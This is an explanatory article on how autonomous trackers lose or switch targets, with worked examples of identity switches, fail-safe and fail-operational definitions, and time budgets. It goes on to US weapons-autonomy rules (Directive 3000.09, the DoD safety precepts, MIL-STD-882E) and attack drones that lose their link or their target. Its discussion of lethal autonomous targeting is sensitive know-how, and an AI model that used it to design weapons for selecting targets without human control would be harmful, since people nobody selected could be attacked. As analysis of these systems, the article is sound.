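# Fail-safe and fail-operational behaviour when an autonomous system loses track of its target

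## How a system loses a target and what it can do next

Many autonomous systems follow one particular object. A camera drone films a cyclist, a car keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, a radiotherapy machine aims its beam at a tumour that moves as the patient breathes, a spacecraft approaches the station where it will dock, and some weapons steer towards a selected target. Any of these systems can lose its target or keep following the wrong object. It can then stop, continue in a reduced way, continue as before, or ask a person. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it responds to a fault by giving up its function and entering a defined safe condition, and fail-operational if it keeps its function, safely and at full performance, despite the fault. Both terms concern faults, which are abnormal conditions that can make a part fail, but much of the trouble with lost targets arises because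 a system can lose one while every part works.

### From detections to a track

A detector is software that searches each camera image or radar sweep and reports the objects in it, usually as a box with a position, a size and a confidence score. It has no memory, so a cyclist who appears in two successive images is reported as two separate detections. The system uses successive detections to build a track, which is a running estimate of where one object is and how it moves. Each track also implies that the object in it now is the same one as before.

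*Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (Chou, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracker for vehicles filmed from drones. Most of its steps come from older, widely used designs. At the start of each frame, a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a forecast with noisy measurements, predicts each tracked box's current position, assuming the object has kept its velocity. The filter also computes the likely size of the prediction error.

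The tracker then pairs its predictions with the new detections. It first rejects implausible pairs using a test called a gate. It divides the distance between prediction and detection by the expected error, squares the result, and rejects the pair if the figure exceeds 5.99. If the error model is right, a correct pair passes 95 percent of the time. Each remaining pair gets a mismatch score. In the chosen setting, 50 percent of the score depends on that distance, 40 percent on how closely the detection resembles earlier pictures of the object, and 10 percent on how much the predicted and detected boxes overlap. An algorithm then picks the pairings with the lowest total score. Other trackers calculate the score differently. *ModTrack* (2026) starts from the Gaussian likelihood, which is how probable the detection would be if prediction errors followed a bell curve.

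In the last step, the update, the tracker moves its estimate towards the matched detection and reduces its stated error. The tracker of Chou and colleagues also stores the new picture in the track's appearance memory.

When no detection fits a track, the tracker continues it by prediction alone, which engineers call coasting. Nothing corrects the prediction while a track coasts, so its error grows with every frame. Chou and colleagues delete a track after 30 consecutive misses, which is one second of video at 30 frames a second, and confirm a new track only after three consecutive matches. *Optimizing Cooperative Multi-Object Tracking using Graph Signal Processing* (2025) uses the same kind of rules.

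### Three ways to lose a cyclist

The owner of a camera drone might tap one cyclist on the screen. This tap is the designation, a person's act of marking an object as the target. The drone then follows the cyclist along a road with trees and other cyclists.

In the simplest failure, the rider passes under the trees and detections stop. The software almost always registers this because it already counts frames without a detection.

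In another failure, the detector keeps finding the rider but changes the rider's label from cyclist to pedestrian to unknown object and back. If the software uses a different motion model for each class, the forecast jumps with every new label, and if it attaches the track's history to the class, the history restarts. The software could detect this failure with a simple count of label changes.

The third failure is the identity switch: the track continues but has moved to a different object. Suppose the drone's cyclist comes out from behind a van next to another rider. The detector reports two cyclists, one 3 m from the predicted position and the other 4 m away. Let the position error be Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 2 m in each direction, and suppose that exactly one of the two is the right rider, with nothing beforehand to favour either. The odds for the nearer one are then

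exp[(4² − 3²) / (2σ²)] = exp(7/8) ≈ 2.4,

which gives a probability of about 0.71. Now let the drone coast for longer before the two riders appear, so that the error has widened to 5 m. The distances are the same, but the odds fall to exp(7/50) ≈ 1.15 and the probability to about 0.53. The nearer detection is still the best match. It is also little better than a coin toss. (Both figures flatter the tracker somewhat, since they leave out the possibility that the right rider is still behind the van.)

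The gate rules out neither detection. With an error of 2 m, the two detections score 2.25 and 4, both under the limit of 5.99. With an error of 5 m, they score 0.36 and 0.64, so they look like better matches than before. The larger error also widens the gate from about 5 m around the prediction to about 12 m. Appearance might separate the riders if one wears red and the other blue, but it is a weak cue from the air. Chou and colleagues counted 224 identity switches when they matched vehicles by appearance alone, compared with 194 by motion alone and 179 by box overlap alone.

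A wrong match is the hardest failure to notice because it improves every number the software would use to check its tracking. A Kalman filter reduces its estimated error after any update, by an amount that does not depend on where the detection was. If the camera can locate a rider to within 1 m, a single match reduces the estimated error from 5 m to just under 1 m, even if it is the wrong rider. From the next frame on, the wrong cyclist appears where the filter predicts, so the empty-frame counter stays at zero, the label stays steady and the estimated error stays small. More data does not correct the mistake. *How Far Are We?* (2026), an evaluation of language models on mathematical modelling problems, notes in its description of the tracking task that later prediction or smoothing cannot remedy swapped or lost tracks.

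There may be earlier signs inside the tracker. Inoue, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking*, studied trackers that carry a learned description of each object from frame to frame, using videos of dancers and athletes who look alike and cross each other's paths. The trackers sometimes switched one person's identity with another's even when the detector had found each person correctly. In the three frames before a switch, the description changed more abruptly than usual, by an average of 2.9 units for the dancers, compared with the usual 1.2, and 4.6 for the athletes, compared with 1.5. Given one moment from just before a switch and one stable moment, the size of the change correctly identifies which is which about 84 percent of the time for the dancers and 89 percent for the athletes. It would still make a poor alarm. Inoue and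 colleagues point out that abrupt movement or a return from behind an obstacle also produces large changes, and stable moments far outnumber those before a switch, so most alarms would probably be false. Three frames also last only a tenth of a second at ordinary video rates, which is too short for a person to act.

Chou and colleagues ran six trackers on the same 20 test sequences and counted 941 switches for SORT, an early and simple design, 416 for DeepSORT, 382 for BoT-SORT, 172 for their own, 153 for OC-SORT and 139 for ByteTrack. These totals don't show how often a system ends up following the wrong object, which happens when an old track number moves to a new object. Benchmarks count a switch whenever the same object receives a new track number, as Inoue and colleagues define it, so the totals also include cases where the system would simply lose its target. For example, one vehicle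 in the tests of Chou and colleagues vanished for 50 frames and came back under a new number, because lost tracks were deleted after 30 frames. A drone following that vehicle would have registered a loss.

Designers can make wrong matches rarer. *Radar-Informed 3D Multi-Object Tracking under Adverse Conditions* (2026), which treats mismatched detections as the primary cause of identity switches, checks each pairing both forwards and backwards in time. Chou and colleagues require close agreement in motion and overlap from any pair that fails the appearance test, because "a wrong match between similar neighboring vehicles is worse than a missed one". *State Estimation* (2026) describes an older method from radar work that updates the track with a probability-weighted average of all plausible detections instead of choosing one. With the two cyclists on opposite sides of the predicted position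 and odds near even, that average lies almost exactly between them, where there is no cyclist. *Asynchronous Multi-Object Tracking with an Event Camera* (2025) is more cautious. Its tracker only predicts while a measurement could belong to several tracks, and resumes updating when the ambiguity has passed. This avoids a bad guess but means more coasting, which makes a correct match less likely, as the cyclist example shows.

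### What "fail-safe" and "fail-operational" commit a system to

Engineers do not use consistent terms for how a system should behave when something goes wrong. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) reviewed the literature on road vehicles and found many publications that used "fail-operational", "fail-degraded" or "fail-safe" without defining them. Other publications gave conflicting definitions. Some writers define a fail-operational system as one that continues at full function, while others require it to preserve only a core function until it can reach a safe condition. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, defines none of the three terms, although its second edition (ISO, 2018) added guidance on fault tolerance.

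"Fail-operational" has more than one meaning, so a buyer who asked two suppliers for a fail-operational drone could get two quite different machines. Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, apply the term to a car that switches through several degraded modes. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) reports another usage, in which a fail-operational system has no safe state to fall back on.

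Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. They give each combination of faults f an operability value o(f). The value is 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified functionality, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide that functionality, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. To distinguish full from reduced operation, they compare available performance, which is what the system can still deliver, with nominal performance, which is what it should deliver without faults.

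In this example, the drone's specified functionality is to follow the designated cyclist, and its nominal performance is to do so at speeds up to 30 km/h. The drone carries two identical main cameras, a weaker spare camera and a satellite-navigation receiver. It needs the receiver to hover in one place.

| Faults | What the drone does | o(f) | Performance | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One main camera fails | Follows as before with the other | 1 | Nominal | Fail-operational |
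| Both main cameras fail | Follows with the spare, but only up to 15 km/h | 1 | Below nominal | Fail-degraded |
| All three cameras fail | Stops following and hovers in clear air | 0 | Function given up | Fail-safe |
| All three cameras and the navigation receiver fail | Stops following and drifts on the wind towards a wood | −1 | Irrelevant | Fail-unsafe |

All four rows describe the same drone with different faults. A regime therefore applies to a system only for a stated combination of faults. Stolte and colleagues insist on this because a single combination that the designers have not covered is enough to invalidate a label given to the whole system. Car makers commonly assume that only one fault occurs at a time. Under that assumption, this drone may count as fail-operational for camera faults, but the label does not cover the failure of both main cameras.

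The safe state has a similar limit, because it depends on the surroundings. Hovering is safe over an empty field but may not be safe in the path of a landing helicopter, or with one minute of battery left. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car that pulls over after a fault, which other road users may have to adapt to. They also discuss a steering system with two motors. If one motor fails and goes slack, it has failed safely, but the car can still steer only if the other is strong enough.

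When an identity switch makes the drone film the wrong cyclist, nothing in the drone has broken, so f is the empty set. Stolte and colleagues assume that a fault-free system provides its function in a safe state, so their taxonomy would classify this drone as operational, the best category available. They acknowledge that their regimes presume a sufficient specification and a complete account of the technology's limits, and they leave other cases for later work.

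ISO 26262 draws the same boundary. It covers only hazards from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems and excludes the systems' nominal performance. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from performance limits. The two kinds of hazard are not always easy to separate in practice. Fu and colleagues list missed objects and "ghost" objects, which the software reports although nothing is there, in the same table as crashed processors and corrupted memory. They propose to catch them by comparing sensors of different kinds. For the drone, that could mean adding a radio beacon to the cyclist's handlebars. If the positions of the beacon and the track diverge, the software has evidence that the camera could not provide that the track has switched to another object.

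The definition of a safe state still applies to a drone that is following the wrong cyclist, even though no regime fits it. Stolte and colleagues deliberately removed the ISO 26262 condition that a failure must have occurred, so one can still ask whether the drone poses an unreasonable risk. A filming drone at a decent distance may well pose none, but the answer would be different for a machine that delivers something to its target.

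### The time budget

The system has to act before the point after which harm can no longer be prevented, so its time budget runs from the onset of the problem to that point. Car engineers quantify this budget with the fault-tolerant time interval of ISO 26262. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) defines the interval as the minimum time span from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. An adapted version in *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020) adds the condition that the protective mechanism stays inactive, so the interval measures how soon harm could follow a fault if nobody intervened.

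*Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) states that the time to detect a fault plus the time to react and reach the safe state must be less than the fault-tolerant time interval.

Suppose the drone's cameras fail five seconds before it would hit the trees on its present course. The software takes one second to declare a loss, after 30 empty frames, and the drone needs two more to brake to a hover. That leaves two seconds for anything else, including asking the owner a question. The real margin is slightly wider, because a braking drone covers less ground than a cruising one. A designer who raised the limit to 90 empty frames, to recover more riders from behind long obstacles, would use up those two seconds.

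The calculation looks more precise than its inputs are. Jones and colleagues note that engineers can record when a fault occurs, but that current practice leaves the onset of the hazardous event to subjective judgement. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) criticises ISO 26262 for requiring the interval to be divided up while offering very little guidance on how to do it. The rule fails for an identity switch because the detection time has no upper limit. If no check reveals the switch, detection and reaction cannot fit within any interval, however quickly the drone can brake.

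The time budget also explains why people pay for fail-operational equipment. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) states that a system needs fail-operational behaviour when switching it off does not immediately lead to a safe state. A drone over a meadow can simply stop, but a car in the fast lane has to keep steering for a while first.

### Asking, refusing and running out of time

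In the example of the two cyclists, at either 0.71 or 0.53, the software can do something other than choose the nearer rider if it detects that the match is doubtful.

In confirm mode, the system asks an operator to confirm or re-designate the target before it continues. The operator re-designates a target the same way as they first designated it, by tapping the screen, but does so after its identity has become uncertain. The drone might slow down, draw a box around each rider and wait for its owner to choose. Under refusal, the system stops acting on the target until a person designates it again. The drone hovers, and restarting is entirely up to its owner.

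Refusal and confirm mode both leave it to a person to identify the target. A drone that refuses to continue is safe without an answer, provided it can hover safely where it is. However, it will lose riders whom a quick tap would have kept in view, since a cyclist at 20 km/h covers more than 50 m in ten seconds and may be out of view when the owner looks up. Confirm mode keeps the chance of carrying on, but the time the owner takes to read, look and tap adds to the reaction time. Two seconds is very little time for an owner who may have been watching the road. The owner can also tap the wrong rider. Which option does less harm depends on how quickly and accurately people answer, and on how harmful stopping is compared with following the wrong object.

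Confirm mode also needs a timeout default, which is what the system does if the operator has not answered when the time runs out. A well-known example comes from SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary for automated driving. Schorn (2021), in *Fail-Operational Strategies for Highly-Integrated Automotive ECUs*, explains the sequence J3016 sets out for cars that drive themselves but need a person ready to take over. After a failure, the car prompts that person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. If nobody responds, it may stop in its lane and switch on the hazard lights. Schorn also observes that J3016 gives no specific time limits, only phrases such as "timely manner".

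In confirm mode, the drone's default action when its owner doesn't reply matters more than the mode's name. If the drone hovers, the result is the same as refusing, but a few seconds later, which is acceptable only if the time budget allows the delay. If it follows the nearer rider, it does so without confirmation, and after a long stretch of coasting it follows a stranger almost half the time.

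## United States rules for weapons with an uncertain target

A weapon that follows the wrong target can use force against people nobody selected. The main American rule on that risk is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in weapon systems* (2023). It is internal policy, not law, and binds the department's own organisations, from the offices that design weapons to the commanders who use them. It covers guided weapons that follow or choose targets by themselves, but not mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

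The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, although it may track them, time the shot and home in on them unaided. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. If a semi-autonomous weapon drifts from the selected tank to another of the same model, it is therefore attacking a target that no operator selected, even though it has recognised the model correctly.

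### Terminate or obtain operator input

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) of the directive comes closest to a rule for a weapon that runs into trouble during an engagement. It requires testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints that are consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

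Terminating the engagement is close to what the previous section called refusal, and obtaining operator input is confirm mode. The paragraph permits either and gives no criterion for choosing between them, so two manufacturers could both comply with weapons that behave quite differently. A munition with no link back to its operator can only terminate.

The wording does settle part of the timeout default. In the earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a weapon in difficulty had to "seek" more input. Since 2023 it has had to "obtain" it. A weapon that sends a question, receives no answer and carries on has arguably sought input, but it has not obtained any. Under the current wording, then, silence cannot count as permission to continue. The drafters may only have been tidying the prose, but the result is stricter either way. (They also dropped the word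 "human" before "operator", which changes nothing, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.)

The paragraph does not specify how long a weapon may wait for an answer, what it should do in the meantime, or how soon it must detect that it can no longer stay within its limits. The only timeframe is the one the commander and operator intended, which could be thirty seconds or several hours. The glossary comes closer to a time budget in its definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, whose operators must be able to intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That is the right end point for a time budget, but the glossary gives no number or method for calculating one.

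The directive also does not mention track identity. Suppose an operator selects a truck to be attacked within ten minutes, inside a certain valley. The truck passes behind a barn, a similar truck comes out, and the track continues on the second truck. The weapon can still complete its engagement on time and inside the valley, so nothing in the paragraph requires it to stop or ask the operator. The phrase "operational constraints" could be read to include hitting the selected truck, although it extends a list of limits on when and where an attack takes place. Even that reading would not help much, because a weapon that has not detected the switch has no signal that it is failing to comply.

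Other parts of the directive do treat the outcome as wrong. They define force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target as an "unintended engagement". The directive also defines failure far more broadly than the car standards define a fault. Failure includes any inability of the system to perform as intended, with listed causes including human error, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. A weapon that follows the wrong target with every part working has therefore failed under Directive 3000.09, whereas the taxonomy of Stolte and colleagues would class it as operational.

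However, the duty that comes with this definition is general. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which according to the glossary means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not to the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could reach by never engaging. The directive therefore does not support designing a weapon not to engage at the slightest doubt, and it does not specify how much doubt is acceptable.

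The directive classes "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the probability that only the targets selected by the operator are in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. These weapons therefore rely on planning before launch to keep to the operator's selection, and nobody confirms the target afterwards.

The weapon's category determines who checks that it follows these rules. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the officials must verify that the weapon is designed to end an engagement or obtain operator input when it cannot keep within its limits. The fielding checklist does not repeat this item, but it requires tests under realistic conditions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review if they have no mode intended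 for autonomous operation. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attack by engaging equipment rather than people. Patriot batteries were doing similar work in 2003 when they shot down friendly aircraft. The requirement to end the engagement or obtain input still applies to all of these exempt weapons, but it is enforced through the ordinary acquisition process. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in an urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the requirement itself.

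### The missing sentence about lost communications

The 2012 directive required that, if communications degraded or failed, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not previously selected. The 2023 directive has no equivalent sentence.

| Point | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Timeframe | Timeframe, area and other relevant constraints |
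| Weapon cannot keep within them | Terminate, or seek human operator input | Terminate, or obtain operator input |
| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" compliance | Provide "sufficient confidence" of compliance |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform loses communications | No new targets without prior human selection | No specific rule |

The definitions still cover much of what the deleted rule covered. A weapon designed to pick new targets after losing its link does so without an operator, so it is autonomous in that mode and needs senior approval under the 2023 text unless an exception applies. The old rule was one of the conditions for avoiding senior review rather than an absolute ban, and the 2012 directive let the department submit weapons that fell outside those conditions to senior officials for approval. Under both versions, a weapon with this behaviour would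 generally have needed approval from the same level of official.

In 2012 the rules stated plainly what a weapon must not do when its link failed. That instruction has been removed, and since 2023 engineers have had to infer it from the definitions of "autonomous", "semi-autonomous" and "target selection". They will do this less reliably than they would read an explicit instruction.

Even the old sentence left a gap. It barred new targets but allowed a weapon to continue towards one that an operator had selected before the link failed. It assumed that the weapon could still tell which object that was. A lost link is exactly the situation in which no operator can look at the picture and correct a switch. (What attack drones reportedly do in that situation is a matter for the next section.)

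### What the safety precepts recommend

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) gives more detailed advice. Two Pentagon offices wrote it for safety engineers, programme managers and designers. It lists short principles, called precepts, and explains each with examples. The guide predates the current directive and cites the 2012 text by paragraph number, so some of its cross-references point to paragraphs that no longer exist.

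The guide uses "control entity" to mean a person or software with authority to command the system. Several precepts that seem to require human confirmation can therefore also be met by software. For example, the guide recommends that weapons fire only with human consent, or with the consent of a control entity under criteria that an operator has set or verified in advance. It also allows the launch itself to count as authorisation to fire.

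The guide also defines a safe state in two incompatible ways. The main text describes it as a state with an acceptable level of risk for the mode and environment, which is close to the definition that Stolte and colleagues use. By that standard, "weapons armed" is a safe state while the system engages a target, "except to the enemy". The glossary instead defines it as a state in which the system can do no harm to humans or other entities, a test that an armed weapon could hardly ever meet. Only the first definition is workable during an attack, but it makes safety depend on track identity, since an armed weapon heading for a truck is in a safe state only if the truck is the right target.

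Design precept DSP-7 covers changes of state. When the system detects a degraded condition, it should alert the operator and give positive confirmation of the response, which may be to revert to a fail-safe state or to continue. The guide does not make clear whether the operator chooses the response or merely learns of it. If communication fails unexpectedly for a period that each programme sets, the system should revert to a safe state and the display should notify the operator.

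DSP-11 recommends that designers and operators prepare the safe state in advance, so that the system can move to it after any safety-significant failure. In one of its examples, an aircraft loses its command link and flies out of range because nobody programmed a return point. In another, an unmanned boat with a snapped steering cable enters its preset safe state and spins until it runs out of fuel. The guide suggests that a remote shut-off switch would have served better. In a third, an aircraft with energised weapons loses its link just after receiving a command to fire, and it has orders to return to base if the link fails. If the link comes back, the aircraft and its weapons should default to "the planned or expected state", but it is unclear whether that means carrying out the fire command or returning to base. The guide also advises designers to consider a period of validity for safety-significant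 commands, which would at least keep an old fire command from taking effect long afterwards.

DSP-8 recommends an abort function that takes the system to a safe state. Unlike the automatic reactions, an abort does not depend on the software detecting a problem. An operator who sees the weapon approaching the wrong truck can use it. The guide's own example is a system about to engage a friendly target. However, the operator must notice the error and have a working link and enough time to act. Another precept, on common controls, gives the example of an abort switch that requires two separate actions in a fixed order to prevent accidental activation. The second action takes up some of the available time, although the same precept calls for a layout that lets operators complete both actions before a mishap.

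These measures mostly respond to something the system or its operator has detected, but an identity switch may leave nothing to detect, as the cyclist example showed. The guide also makes a recommendation that isn't limited to broken parts. For systems that learn from data, it suggests setting confidence boundaries. If a prediction falls outside them, the system rejects that option and can pass the decision to a person. This would help when two trucks emerge from behind the barn and the software rates the match as poor, but not a few frames later, once the software has matched the wrong truck and its confidence has recovered.

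DSP-6, which covers firing at friendly or unintended targets, more directly addresses whether the weapon has the right target. It calls for the control entity to validate the target selection before firing, even if no fault has occurred. However, the control entity may be software, and the guide recommends identifying the target as early as possible, such as during the planning phase. A check at that stage can't detect a later track switch because there is no track yet.

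The precepts are advisory. They use "should", and according to the guide they are meant to influence designs without dictating them. A programme that departs from a precept should record its engineering reasons, and the official who accepts the risk should review them, but these steps are also only recommended. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how ten military AI projects had used another non-binding document, a 2021 Pentagon memo on responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the memo. Yet four of the ten officials surveyed said their project's requirements were not aligned with it, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment.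 The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early stage, and the findings don't measure compliance with the precepts. They are still a reason not to assume that a finished weapon will follow the precepts.

### Authorisations that expire

DSP-14 recommends that autonomous functions select and engage only targets that an authorised human has defined beforehand. After a critical fault, the weapon should fail safe and not select and engage targets by itself. After a detected fault in its target classification, it should alert the operator and not select or engage individual targets or even specific groups configured in advance. The guide does not explain how the weapon returns to service.

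A classification fault is not an identity switch, however. The software that labels the second truck "truck" is working perfectly.

The remaining advice in DSP-14 concerns communications problems. The weapon should not select and engage targets that no operator has chosen, a rule repeated from the 2012 directive. If an operator has confirmed a target, the authorisation should expire after a time suited to the mission.

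The expiry time is the most useful idea in the guide for a target of uncertain identity, because a clock runs whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. Its effect is easiest to see with the camera drone. Suppose the drone's track jumps to another rider at random, on average once in ten minutes of filming, and never jumps back. The probability that the drone is still following the right rider t minutes after the owner's last tap is then

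P(t) = exp(−t/10).

This gives about 0.90 after one minute, 0.61 after five and 0.37 after ten. If the owner's designation expires after one minute, the chance that the drone is following a stranger never exceeds about 10 percent. With a five-minute expiry, it reaches 39 percent just before each renewal. With the shorter limit, the owner has to tap 60 times an hour instead of 12, and the drone has to stop, or do something else harmless, whenever the owner misses a tap.

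Switches from one rider to another cluster where riders cross or disappear behind things, so a fixed timer will prompt the owner too often on an empty road and too seldom in a crowd. A designer could also let the designation lapse after any long period of coasting, though that again depends on the software detecting the coasting. Renewal also helps only if the owner looks at the rider. After a switch, an owner who taps "yes" on whichever rider is in the box will keep the tracker on a stranger for another minute.

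The guide gives no figure for the expiry time and refers to the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when the military may use force. It also introduces expiry as a measure for communications trouble. If a programme read that literally and started the expiry period only when the link failed, the limit would not cover a switch of targets while the link was working. The directive has no expiry rule for an operator's selection, but its requirement to stay within the intended timeframe has a similar effect when that timeframe is short.

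### How MIL-STD-882E counts the time left to intervene

The precepts are meant to fit into a wider safety programme under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard practice for system safety. Edition E dates from 2012, and both the 2021 guide and the 2023 directive cite it. The standard covers mishaps, which the guide defines as events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage. That includes the death of a bystander in the wrong truck but not the destruction of the intended target.

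For software, the standard combines the severity of the worst mishap the software could contribute to with a control category, which describes how much authority the software has and what else could prevent the mishap. Software falls into the highest category, autonomous, if it controls potentially dangerous hardware and nothing else can detect a problem and intervene in time to prevent the mishap. The category below, semi-autonomous, covers software with similar authority where the time budget allows independent safety mechanisms to detect the problem and act before harm occurs.

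The two judgements together give a software criticality index, which sets how thoroughly engineers must examine the software. At index 1 they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they do the same but without analysing the code. For a mishap that the standard calls critical, such as a permanent partial disability, autonomous software gets index 1 and semi-autonomous software gets index 2. For a catastrophic mishap, such as a death, both get index 1. Giving an operator time to intervene therefore reduces the required analysis only if the worst outcome is less than fatal, which is not the case for most weapons that could follow the wrong target.

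The directive calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if an operator selects its target, while the standard uses the word for software that leaves time for something else to step in. A fire-and-forget missile is therefore semi-autonomous under the directive, but its guidance software may well be autonomous under the standard if nothing can stop the missile after launch.

The index governs how much work goes into the software, not what the software does when it loses its target. Another part of the standard is relevant to that choice because it ranks ways of dealing with hazards from most to least effective. As the Department of Defense summarises it in the guide, engineers should first try to eliminate a hazard by design, then reduce the risk by altering the design, then add engineered safety features, then warning devices, and only then rely on procedures, training and protective equipment. A weapon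 that terminates an engagement automatically has an engineered safety feature. One that alerts its operator and waits for a decision relies on a warning and on training, which rank lower. By this ordering, a design that asks the operator and terminates if no answer comes is better than one that only asks. The ranking does not show that automatic termination alone is better than this combination, because a feature of any rank is useless if it is never triggered.

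### Whether policy requires a human in the loop

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on the 2023 revision of the directive as a Pentagon official, argued in 2025 that it does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes each decision to use force. Officials and commentators often describe American policy as having this requirement, but the directive's text supports Horowitz. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", defines weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input, and sets out a procedure for approving them. Breaking Defense (2023) likewise reported that the revised directive sets requirements without prohibiting any particular weapon system.

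The opposite impression comes partly from the Pentagon. In 2026 an official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* includes the statement in a Bloomberg report on a revision of American targeting doctrine that April. According to Bloomberg, the revised doctrine describes humans initiating actions as current practice and expects future systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. It also says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The official's statement and Horowitz's argument can both be true, since Horowitz describes what the department's rules require and the official describes its current practice, which can change without anyone amending a directive.

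The terminate-or-ask rule fits the same pattern. It requires a human only if the weapon is to continue beyond its limits, so a weapon that always terminates complies without any human taking part. The guide makes a related distinction for "deterministic checkpoints", where a control entity reviews what the software plans to do. If the control entity does not respond, a semi-autonomous system stops because it needs approval, while a supervised autonomous system proceeds because it stops only if the control entity intercedes. People might describe either arrangement as human control, since both have a human looking at a screen.

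The directive is under revision. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defence secretary to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The policy had never before had a fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text appears to have become public by October, so the 2023 wording is still the version to use, with some caution. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports concern among Democrats in Congress that the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input.

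The United Kingdom takes a broader approach in JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI, which applies to AI across defence and not just to weapons. It builds on a 2022 policy that requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Under that policy, involvement can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so the requirement may be no stricter in practice than the American "appropriate levels of human judgment", although it sounds firmer. A weapon that follows the wrong truck while staying within its preset limits could meet either requirement.

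## Attack drones that lose the control link or the target

An attack drone can lose its control link or its target, and the two failures call for different responses. When the link fails, the operator stops receiving the drone's picture and cannot send it orders, but the drone may still be following the right target. The drone can also lose the target while the link works and the operator has a clear picture. Reports often use the word "autonomous" for both events.

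Suppose an operator designates a truck and jamming then cuts the link. A drone that continues towards the truck is fail-operational if its specified function is only to attack the designated truck. If its function is to attack the truck unless the operator calls the attack off, it has lost part of that function and is at best fail-degraded. Neither label fits if the drone loses track of the truck, because it has no designated target to continue towards and any attack would be on something that nobody chose.

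| | Right truck | Software registers that it has lost the truck | Wrong truck, unnoticed by the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link works | Operator can let the attack proceed or call it off | Operator can designate again or call it off | Operator can call it off after spotting the error |
| Link lost | Drone can continue on the earlier designation, but nobody can call it off | Nobody can designate again, so confirm mode is unavailable | Only a limit set beforehand can stop the attack |

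A drone that does not continue has several alternatives, each with a drawback. It can wait for the link to return, but the truck keeps moving, so two minutes of circling may turn link loss into target loss. It can abort, but that does not settle where the armed drone goes next. It can disarm itself and land, but this leaves explosives for somebody to find. It can destroy itself, which removes the weapon but causes an explosion wherever the drone is. Like hovering for the camera drone, each of these is a safe state only in some surroundings.

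### What fielded drones reportedly do

Public evidence about these reactions is thin. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how much people were involved in individual attacks. According to activists in Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armies have already used drones that can strike targets independently, but only in a few instances. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* relays a Reuters report of concern about autonomous capabilities in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. None of these accounts describes what a particular drone did when it lost its link or its target.

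The best-known official claim comes from a United Nations panel of experts, which reported in 2021 that the Kargu-2, a drone made by the Turkish company STM, had been used in Libya. The panel described it as able to attack without a data connection to its operator. STM answered that the drone attacks only on an operator's order. Both statements can be true if an operator chooses the target before the connection drops, but not if the drone finds its own target, as the panel suggested it could with the phrase "fire, forget and find". The panel published no test that would settle the matter.

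Companies that supply Ukraine describe a narrower behaviour, in which the pilot marks a vehicle and the drone continues towards it after jamming cuts the link. This deals with link loss but leaves open what the drone does if the marked vehicle enters a wood and a different vehicle comes out.

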